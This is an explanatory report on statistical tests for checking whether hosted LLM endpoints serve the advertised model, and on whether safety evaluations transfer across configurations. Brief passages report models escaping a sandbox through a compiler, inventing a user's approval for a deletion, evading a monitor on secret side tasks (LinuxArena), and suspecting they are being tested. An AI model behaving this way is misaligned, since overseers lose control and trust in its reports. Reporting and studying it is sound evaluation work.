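Suppose two reference replies match at 30 positions on average, two endpoint replies also match at 30, and a mixed pair, with one reply from each source, matches at 24. The distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, mixed pairs would match as often as the others and the distance would be close to zero.

Chance alone can push the distance away from zero. To find out how far, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the test flags the endpoint if its distance is larger than 95% of the distances from the shuffled sets.

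In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the equality test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked copies. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own model's text.) The test was much weaker at telling an fp16 copy from an fp32 one. These simulations compared tokens, but commercial endpoints often return only text, and comparing characters instead reduced the power. Even then, the test always detected when one model replaced another, except for some swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

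In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both an fp32 and an fp16 copy of the model, and set the false alarm rate at 1%. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. If all 31 had been faithful, the test would be expected to flag fewer than one by chance. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

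A large distance does not always mean worse answers. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their scores were. Passing the test doesn't prove that a host runs full precision either. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two hosts that had disclosed optimisations that can change replies, in its case quantisation. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper states that the company did not learn of the work before publication.)

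### Ranking each reply against a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. But the tester must also run the model locally and see the score it gives each token, so the method works only for models with published weights.

The tester sends 100 prompts to the endpoint and generates 100 replies to each prompt with a local copy of the model. The tester then scores each reply by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy. A token has rank 3 if it was the copy's third most likely choice, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks. A four-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.27.

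Next, the tester finds where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 local replies to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its position is 0.37. When the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, every position between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. An endpoint that picks unlikely tokens too often will have too many positions near 1. A standard statistical test checks whether the spread is more uneven than chance would explain.

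Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the equality test, giving each 100 replies from the endpoint. They varied the share of replies from a quantised copy between none and all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that could not detect the copy would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

| Model | Copy | Rank test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
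| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test could reliably detect an 8-bit copy, though rounding weights to 8 bits usually has little effect on quality or refusals. The tests were much better at detecting a more dangerous change, hidden system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety training. The rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on these prompts.

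Both tests also gave more false alarms than intended. When the researchers moved an unchanged model from one type of GPU to another, the rank test flagged it in 6% to 9% of trials and the equality test in 8% to 14%, although the target for both was 5%.

### The missing space

The equality test flagged one commercial endpoint, Hugging Face's hosted copy of Mistral-7B, in every trial, as it might if the host had swapped in another model. The rank test flagged it in only 19% of trials.

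Zhu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing space at the start of each of the endpoint's replies. A test that compares text position by position is very sensitive to this, because everything after the missing space moves one place to the left. For example, " the cat" and "the cat" do not match at any position. When the researchers put the space back, the equality test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials, in line with the rank test.

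The equality test had found a real difference, but one that few customers would care about. A flag is therefore a reason to read the replies and look for the cause, but it does not show that a host has cut corners. The same researchers found larger differences at Nebius and Novita, where both tests flagged Llama-3.2-3B in more than 94% of trials, but the tests alone cannot identify the cause there either.

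### Recomputing each token

Random sampling makes replies vary, so the equality and rank tests need many replies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that randomness. Many inference engines add a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to the score of each candidate token. They then choose the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula. The random numbers come from a seed, so a tester who knows the seed and the sampling code can reproduce them.

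The tester feeds the endpoint's finished reply through a trusted local copy in a single pass and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position. If z_i is the copy's score for token i, g_i its random number, T the temperature and c the token that the endpoint returned, the gap at that position is

$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

For example, at a temperature of 1, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and random numbers of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 have totals of 2.1, 1.9 and 0.3, so the copy picks the first token. If the endpoint returned the second, the gap is 0.2, which rounding might explain, but if it returned the third, the gap is 1.8, which is much harder to explain that way. The tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from setups known to be correct.

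Even on different hardware, correct copies usually chose the same token more than 98% of the time. Because so little varies, the test needs few tokens. It separated 4-bit weights from correct copies almost perfectly within 300 tokens, the length of one long reply. Finding an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. (The rank test, which uses up to 3,000 tokens from the endpoint, struggled with 4-bit copies of some models.)

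The results were weaker for the largest model, Qwen3-30B, when the researchers accepted several GPU setups as correct. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the standard version of the test could not detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 even after 10,000 tokens. Running the same model on Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM produced gaps at least as large as those from an 8-bit cache. The researchers considered this too large to treat as noise and left that setup out of their main baseline. Someone else could reasonably count it as correct and get a less sensitive test.

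### Five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B

Customers can rarely use the shared-seed method on a commercial endpoint, because it requires the host to accept a seed and reveal its sampling code. At temperature zero there are no random numbers to reproduce, so the tester only needs to check whether the endpoint chose the top token of the tester's own copy. Karvonen and colleagues ran this temperature-zero check on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens from each host. They also ran four copies of their own to see how large a gap each would cause: one in bf16, one with 8-bit weights, one with an 8-bit cache and one with 4-bit weights.

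Groq's gap was between the gaps of the bf16 copy and the copy with an 8-bit cache, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the copy with 8-bit weights. Both results fit what the hosts advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had larger gaps. Based on their replies, Cerebras and DeepInfra seem to have used an older version of Llama's chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The researchers offer no specific explanation for Hyperbolic. If they had assumed that larger gaps meant lower precision, they would have accused at least two hosts on weak evidence.

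This kind of audit is cheap to run and would catch many accidental mistakes. But it covers only requests at temperature zero, and most customers sample at higher temperatures, so it might miss an error in the sampling code, such as a faulty top-p cutoff.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

A tester without a copy of the weights can still test which known model an endpoint most resembles. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) does this with prompts such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. Parikh collected answers to 96 such prompts from 94 models and counted how often each model gave each answer.

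The method identifies an endpoint's model by calculating how likely each candidate is to give the endpoint's answers. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in 6 of 8 samples and another never did. After a small adjustment to avoid zero probabilities, their chances of giving that answer might be 0.61 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Adding a system prompt lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

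In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models sold through OpenRouter, at a total cost of $7.20. The closest match was the advertised model for 92 of them. The other four needed follow-up tests:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Rank of the advertised model among 94 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Reasoning turned off |
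| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The evidence against the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint is strong because it comes from more than one test. When asked its name and maker, the endpoint identified itself as Google's Gemma 4 in two of three replies. It also charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages, as hosts of Gemma 4 did, while other hosts of Maverick charged for 15, 40 and 21. The endpoint's host replied that it was running Meta's official 8-bit release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

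Changing one setting can make a model look like a different model. When Parikh turned reasoning off at other hosts of Kimi K2.5, the three that gave usable answers also matched the older Kimi K2. An outsider therefore cannot use one-word answers to distinguish K2.5 with reasoning off from K2.

Because the method tolerates small changes, it is good at finding a swapped model but poor at checking a configuration. A separate comparison of each endpoint with other hosts of the same model flagged 22 endpoints as different, and 18 of those still matched the advertised model. Other work from 2026 aims at finer distinctions. Parikh reports that a method called FLIPS, which asks for random-looking binary sequences, correctly identified 96% of 237 cases, counting the same weights under a different system prompt or precision as separate cases. Bruckner's method uses single-token answers to check whether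 a model is the one claimed, and can be set to miss 7.3% of substitutions and wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models.

### Gateways and agent services

Many customers buy access through a gateway such as OpenRouter, and a gateway could send only some requests to a cheaper model. Unofficial resellers are a particular concern. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey in which about 45.8% of the endpoints checked failed a fingerprint test, and one sold as GPT-5 looked like a small Chinese open model.

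The method that Zhang, Zhang and Qin propose, IRIS, estimates how much of the traffic another model handles. It asks the endpoint for random digits or short strings, whose patterns differ between models, and counts the replies that look unlike the advertised model. If f is the share of such replies from the endpoint, a the share from the genuine model and q the share from the substitute, then the substitute's share of the traffic is

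$$\epsilon = \frac{f - a}{q - a}$$

For example, if the genuine model gives an odd-looking reply 5% of the time, the substitute 65% and the endpoint 23%, the substitute is handling (23 − 5) / (65 − 5), or 30%, of requests. IRIS first runs a small trial on known models to work out how many requests the audit will need. In tests on commercial models that its questions could tell apart well, it detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. Smaller shares take more requests to detect, roughly in inverse proportion to the share.

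IRIS is not designed to detect changes in temperature or reasoning effort, on the grounds that a gateway paid by the token gains nothing from making them. A customer might still want to know about them.

IRIS compared pairs of hosts that sold the same model and found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, which its designers attribute to quantisation and differences in GPU software. Artificial Analysis found most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro on par with its reference. The two results are compatible because a sensitive test can detect differences too small to affect a benchmark score. But if nearly every pair of hosts differs detectably, customers learn very little from a yes-or-no answer, and the size and cause of the difference matter more.

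Agent services complicate detection further because a host may insert instructions or tool descriptions before the customer's message. AgentProv, a 2026 method that Parikh describes, audits these services by asking questions about tool use and comparing token counts. It detected departures from the official chat template in 44% of 75 open-model endpoints, some because the host had added a system prompt. With an added prompt, the equality test rejected models with the correct weights 67% of the time, and the rank test rejected them 53% of the time.

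AgentProv counts these as false alarms, which is right if the test is meant to check whether the host runs the advertised weights. For a customer who wants the agent to behave as it did in testing, they are correct detections. Faults in the prompt alone once made Kimi K2 lose most of its tool calls.

### What a host could still conceal

A host could best hide a change by making it small or rare, or by applying it only to requests unlike the tester's. None of these methods can rule out such a change. The rank test has not been tried against an opponent who knows exactly how it works, and Parikh did not test the one-word method against a host trying to defeat it. Passing is therefore better evidence against accidental changes than against deliberate deception.

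Text added to a prompt is also only partly visible to the customer. Parikh asked models for today's date with no system prompt. The request to Grok 4.7 was billed for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, so something had added a long hidden prefix. Four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models knew the correct date even though each request was billed for only 11 tokens, so the date must have reached them without being billed. The test cannot show whether the developer or the gateway supplied the extra information, because Parikh sent the requests through OpenRouter.

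### Closed models have no outside reference

Outsiders can check a reseller of a closed model against the developer's own service. *KBF* (2026) asks both endpoints for numerical facts and reports whether the endpoints appear to be the same. This only tests whether the reseller matches the developer. The rank test and DiFR cannot check the developer's endpoint, because they need a reference copy of the model and outsiders cannot run one.

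Outsiders can save replies from a developer's model and use the equality test to compare them with later ones. A clear difference would show that something had changed, but it could be the weights, the precision, the system prompt or the sampling code. The test would probably miss rare faults. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, for example, at first affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Comparing replies over time also requires a period when the model was known to be unaltered. Claude Fable 5 had its hidden limits from launch, so there were no earlier replies to compare against. Based on Anthropic's estimate of how much traffic the limits affected, a tester who sent 250 ordinary requests would have had about a 7% chance of receiving at least one altered reply, and nothing would have marked it as altered.

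A developer could in principle use cryptographic proofs to show that it ran a particular model without publishing the weights, but these are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need about 41 days of computation for a single 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. Other researchers have proposed special hardware that can attest to the software it is running. In one version of DiFR, the host sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each reply, and this version detected 4-bit weights within two tokens. But checking the record requires the weights, so with a closed model only the developer, or someone it trusts with a copy, could do it.

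## Do evaluations fix these settings, and do their results carry over?

With a closed model, outsiders depend on tests that the developer runs or allows. Developers publish many of the results in a system card when they release a model. Each result describes the model in one configuration. A customer who uses a different configuration can rely on the result only if the developer states the original conditions and the differences don't affect the result.

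### What a system card states

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good test case because the two products have identical weights. Fable is on general sale, and its classifiers (programs that screen requests for misuse) block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users. The table shows the conditions Anthropic states for five groups of tests. "Not stated" means the description of the tests gives no value.

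| Condition | Harmful requests | Misuse of Claude Code | Influence campaigns | Behavioural audit | Capability benchmarks (standard setup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Final | Final | Variant with reduced safety training | Final | Final |
| Reasoning effort | Thinking on, level not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Varied during the test | Max |
| Sampling settings | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Default", no values |
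| System prompt | None, or claude.ai's | Claude Code's | Not stated | Varied during the test | Not stated |
| Context limit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | At most 1 million tokens |
| Production safeguards | Off | Off | Off | Off (Mythos) | On for Fable, off for Mythos |
| Product or interface | API and claude.ai | Claude Code tools | Simulated social networks | Sandboxed computers, simulated tools | Varies |
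| Chips or cloud service | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic is clearest about the version and the safeguards, and says least about the serving stack. It doesn't name the chips in any of the five descriptions, although the token-selection fault of 2025 affected only one of the three kinds of chip it uses. Describing the sampling settings as "default" is enough for customers who also use the defaults, but only until Anthropic changes them. Moonshot, by contrast, publishes the temperature, top-p value and number of attempts for its AIME maths test score.

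Some published figures also combine configurations. When a model can run with or without thinking, Anthropic averages the results from the two modes. Claude Opus 5's average refusal rate on 112 malicious computer-use tasks was 93.75%, which could mean 93.75% in both modes, or 100% in one and 87.5% in the other. A customer who turns thinking off to save money cannot tell from this average how often the model refuses without thinking.

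Even when an evaluation report states its settings, they can be wrong. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected one test's "1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". It also corrected the effort level it gave for Fable 5's vending-machine test.

Other developers have reported some of the same conditions. Google's 2025 notes on its benchmark scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro named the API, the exact model identifier and default sampling settings. OpenAI warned in its December 2024 card for the reasoning model o1 that scores in production might differ slightly with the system prompt and final parameters, but it did not say by how much. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google.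 It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how safe the models are.

### One set of weights, two safety scores

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's replies to harmful requests both through the API with no system prompt and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. The scores are the share of replies that did not help with the harm.

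| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to 5.33% of the requests on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, about an 11-fold difference with the same weights. The ranking of the models also changed. Fable 5.1 came last on the API, but on claude.ai it practically tied for first and Opus 5 came last, so which of the two looks safer depends on where they were tested.

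Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. It typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, so 5.33% probably overstates the rate of serious harm. The strict grading applied in both settings, though, so it can't by itself explain the gap between them.

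The system prompt made Fable 5.1 refuse slightly more harmless requests, 0.34% on claude.ai compared with none on the API. The prompt did not help in simulated conversations about elections, where the model behaved appropriately throughout in 90% of cases on the API and 88% on claude.ai. That difference is within the margins of error of 5 and 6 points.

Anthropic sometimes uses the system prompt to fix a weakness in the model. When Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic fixed most of the problem by updating the claude.ai prompt. A company that builds its own app on the API writes its own system prompt, so its app matches neither column of the table and lacks the fix unless the company copies it.

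The claude.ai column does not describe the full product either, because Anthropic left out the safeguards it adds in production. It also left them out of the agent tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, where that model refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. In production, classifiers sit between customers and the model, so customers may see fewer harmful replies than this result suggests.

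Classifiers can also change which weights answer. When Fable 5.2, the November 2026 successor to Fable 5.1, blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the subject is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Changing a classifier's threshold therefore changes how many replies under the Fable name come from another model. Anthropic accounted for this when it tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Opus 4.8 took over in those tests whenever a classifier would have passed it the request in production.

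### Tests by outside evaluators

Independent evaluators usually work with the access a developer gives them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release to judge how far it could automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days. METR ran three kinds of task and otherwise relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR's statement, which Anthropic reprints in the card, does not give the effort level, sampling settings or system prompt. METR also says it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

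Evaluators may test a different version of a model from the one released. Anthropic lets outside evaluators test the model with safety training, without it, or both. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing that version is sensible for estimating the most the released model could do, but less useful for predicting how the released model behaves, because later training could have changed its behavior.

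thezvi also quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 for biological research. The teams met significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to particular products and the use of tools rather than to the model's ability. A trial like this measures the model together with its harness, and a better harness might have produced more dangerous results.

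The test environment can also change between models. One of Anthropic's partners tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain the model, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. Fable 5 had done the same on an earlier run. The partner then closed the hole before testing Opus 5. As Anthropic acknowledges, a clean result for Opus 5 doesn't show what it would have done with the hole open.

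An evaluator can test an open model without relying on the developer's service. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek models in 2025, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. This gives the evaluator control over every setting and keeps the test prompts private. But the results apply to the weights as the evaluator served them, without any filters or prompts that DeepSeek adds in its own app. The evaluator also has to set up the template and parser correctly. For example, an evaluator who served Kimi K2 the way vLLM first did would have found that the model hardly ever called tools.

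Scores carry over well when testers match the main conditions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering tasks, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5 using Claude Code as the harness. The public leaderboard, which used the same harness, lists 51.8% and 44.5%. Both differences are within the normal variation between runs. However, Anthropic also calculates its own version of the capabilities index published by the research organisation Epoch AI, and it warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's because its version uses internal benchmark results.

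### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to evaluations that others can reproduce and that are a valid guide to behaviour outside the test. They also commit to drawing out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, for instance by adjusting its computation and tools, and to testing it with the tools and scaffolding it is expected to be used with.

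These last two commitments call for different configurations. A realistic attacker would use the highest effort and the best harness available, and would try to remove the safeguards. The expected user has the default effort, an ordinary system prompt and working safeguards. A developer that tested only the attacker's configuration would learn what the model could do for a criminal, but not how often it gives harmful advice to the public. Anthropic, which says its compliance framework covers the code, tests both kinds of configuration for some risks.

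The code sets goals for test conditions but doesn't list each setting a developer must record. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by researchers in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, comes closer to a checklist. It calls for developers to report which version they tested and how it differed from the released one, which safeguards were active, and how testers drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic's card covers the first two items well. But a developer could satisfy both documents on these points and still leave out the number format, the chips and the inference engine, where several of the faults in earlier incidents occurred.

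### How likely a test is to meet a fault

Suppose a faulty configuration gives a bad reply 5% of the time and handles a share *s* of the traffic. If a tester sends *n* requests through the ordinary service, and each has the same independent chance of reaching the faulty configuration, the chance of seeing at least one bad reply is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.05\,s)^n$$

The 2025 routing bug affected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in its worst hour. The 5% failure rate is an assumption, since Anthropic did not publish one.

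| Where the test runs | Share of requests that reach the fault | Chance of at least one bad reply in 1,000 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, early in the fault | 0.8% | 33% | about 7,500 |
| Production, at the peak | 16% | over 99.9% | about 370 |
| Separate, correctly configured server | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The last row matters most for safety evaluations. A developer that tests a model on a clean server before release learns how the weights behave in the intended configuration. Repeating the test there won't reveal a fault that exists only on some production servers.

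The calculation overestimates the chance that a production test will catch the fault, because it treats requests as independent, and under Anthropic's sticky routing they are not. If a tester sent all 1,000 requests in one session, there would be a 0.8% chance of seeing the fault about 50 times and a 99.2% chance of never seeing it. With 20 sessions of 50 requests each, the chance of at least one bad reply would be about 14%, compared with 33% in the table. Testers are therefore more likely to catch the fault if they spread their requests over many short sessions.

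It also assumes that healthy servers never give bad replies. Suppose they do so 1% of the time. In 1,000 requests, a tester would expect 10 bad replies with no fault and 10.3 with the fault at 0.8% of traffic, while chance moves the count by about 3 either way. At 16% of traffic the expected count is 16.4, which is suspicious but not conclusive. To notice the early fault four times out of five, with a 5% false alarm rate, the tester would need about 600,000 requests even if the healthy rate were known exactly. A safety test with a few thousand prompts could not detect a fault this rare from the overall score.

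Rare behaviour in a healthy model poses a similar problem. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. In one case the model invented a user's approval for deleting a job. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 1,000 completions would have less than a 10% chance of including an example.

Anthropic's behavioural audit improves its chances of finding problems by testing situations where they are likely. In about 4,100 sessions, another model looks for misbehaviour in scenarios mostly written by people for the audit, and it can change the target's system prompt, tools, thinking and effort as it goes. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are still too rare to characterise with any feasible number of investigations. Targeting also doesn't help find faults in the serving stack, because choosing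 a scenario can't direct a request to a faulty server. Monitoring can cover far more traffic than a test and can catch such a fault if the monitor recognises a bad reply.

### Can one strong test cover every configuration?

No developer can test every configuration, so it matters whether a result from one limits what can happen in the others. One view is that a model's abilities and dispositions lie in its weights, so a developer can test the model at its strongest, with maximum effort and no safeguards, and treat the result as a bound for every weaker setting. The opposing view is that behaviour depends on the whole deployed configuration, so the developer must test that configuration.

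For dangerous capabilities, there is good evidence for the first position. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 55.8%. The gap presumably comes from Fable's safeguards. It is about twice the standard error, so chance is possible but less likely. Anthropic also ran simulated influence campaigns with a variant of Mythos 5.1 that had less safety training. The variant's median scores in two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the normal version refused to take part.

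OpenAI took this approach further before it released gpt-oss-120b, because it could not control what others would do with the weights. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. If the fine-tuning was thorough, the result applies to any host's choice of precision, template or sampling settings, since none of these is likely to help an attacker more than deliberate training.

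The strongest configuration can be hard to find. Maximum effort does not always give the highest score. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, with 63.6% on the extended set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended more on its harness than on its effort level. A developer that tested only one plausible "strong" setup could have underestimated either model. When checking its training environments, Anthropic has found that weaker models discover more loopholes if they get much more computation and suitable harnesses and prompts. A ceiling estimated from one quick test is therefore likely to be too low, so developers need to try several strong configurations and take the highest result.

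Some tests also can't measure performance above a certain level. Anthropic thinks the influence-campaign variant performed at or near the limit of what its simulation can measure. It calls the result inconclusive, partly for that reason and partly because the campaigns' targets were simulated people.

A single strong test is much harder to justify when evaluating how a model chooses to behave. No setting is obviously the strongest for refusing harmful requests or respecting limits, so there may be no setting whose results can serve as a bound. On FrontierCode, for example, Fable 5.1 passed more checks of whether its code worked as effort rose, but at high effort and above it also made more small, unrequested changes to files outside the task. The benchmark counts any such change as a failure.

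Anthropic also used a test called LinuxArena to measure how often Mythos 5.1 could complete a secret side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with thinking off and 13.9% with thinking on. Testers who assumed that thinking makes a model more dangerous, and so tested only with it on, would have reported the lower figure. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but the model's reasoning may have given the monitor more to catch.

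The product can matter as much as the effort level. Among four Claude models, Opus 5 was the least likely to refuse malicious requests in Claude Code, at 83.6%, and the most likely to refuse malicious computer-use tasks, at 93.75%. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the Claude Code requests and 85.71% of the computer-use tasks. The two tests used different requests as well as different tools, so they cannot isolate the effect of the product, but they show that a single refusal rate would misrepresent either model.

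A test covers only the inputs that the tester tries, and good results with one system prompt carry over to another only if the model treats the two alike. Fable 5.1 behaved differently on the API and claude.ai. A supporter of the first position could reply that the weights still determine all of this, because they fix how the model responds to each possible input, including every system prompt and effort setting. That is nearly true, apart from rounding and sampling, but the weights don't determine what happens when a faulty engine discards the model's most likely token.

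Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that unknown, severe misalignment that is present across situations is very unlikely. For misalignment that depends on context, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists among its limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Even a test that matches the deployed configuration may not predict how a model behaves in deployment, because the model may notice that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also lists other ways its audits may differ from deployment, such as flaws in its sandboxes and limited coverage of very long tasks, where compaction can change how a model acts.

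On this evidence, a developer can use a few strong configurations to estimate the limits of a model's dangerous capabilities. To assess refusals, restraint and honesty, the developer needs results from the configurations that people use.

### The cost of testing every combination

The number of configurations grows quickly. Suppose a developer wants to test a model like Claude, which has five effort levels, on four surfaces (the bare API, a chat site, a coding tool and a general work agent), with two levels of safeguards and on three kinds of chip. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode for both models that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, which adds a second speed. That makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 240 combinations, although a few may not be on sale.

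Anthropic's test of malicious use of Claude Code has 122 prompts, each run 10 times, or 1,220 runs in total. The table shows what a test of that size would cost under three plans.

| Plan | Configurations | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 240 | 292,800 |
| Every pair of values together at least once | 20 | 24,400 |
| One default, then one change at a time | 12 | 14,640 |

Changing one setting at a time costs the least, but it misses problems that appear only when two settings are combined, such as a model that ignores its system prompt only at low effort. The middle plan covers every pair of settings for about a twelfth of the cost of the full set. It could still miss a fault that needs three conditions, such as a 2025 Claude bug that appeared only on certain chips with certain batch sizes and model configurations. None of the plans covers customers' own system prompts, temperatures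 or context lengths, which have no natural limit.

A developer can reduce testing further by separating the settings that are supposed to change behaviour from those that are not. Effort, system prompts, tools and safeguards belong to the first group and need full safety tests. Chips and inference engines belong to the second group, and fast mode may too. For the second group, the developer can check that each version chooses nearly the same tokens as a reference copy. With a known random seed, Karvonen and colleagues needed only a few hundred tokens to recognise 4-bit weights, so this check would take very little compute compared with thousands of agent runs.

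This shortcut carries some risk, because a small difference in tokens can come with a larger difference in refusals, as it did in one of Kaya's Llama copies. The developer should therefore include some harmful requests in the comparison, particularly ones where the model is close to changing its answer.

Developers also need to repeat some of these tests after release, because a company can change a product's system prompt at any time. Anthropic used a nearly final system prompt for its claude.ai results, and it changed Claude Code's prompt on the day it launched Opus 4.7. A developer at least knows when the prompts in its own products change and can run the tests again.

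The developer of an open model does not control its hosts, and only a host can test its own configuration before customers use it. Moonshot's verifier does not test refusals, so a host might pass it with a quantised copy like the worst of Kadadekar's, which refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding a few hundred harmful requests, along with harmless ones that look similar, would add little to the 15 hours the verifier already takes.
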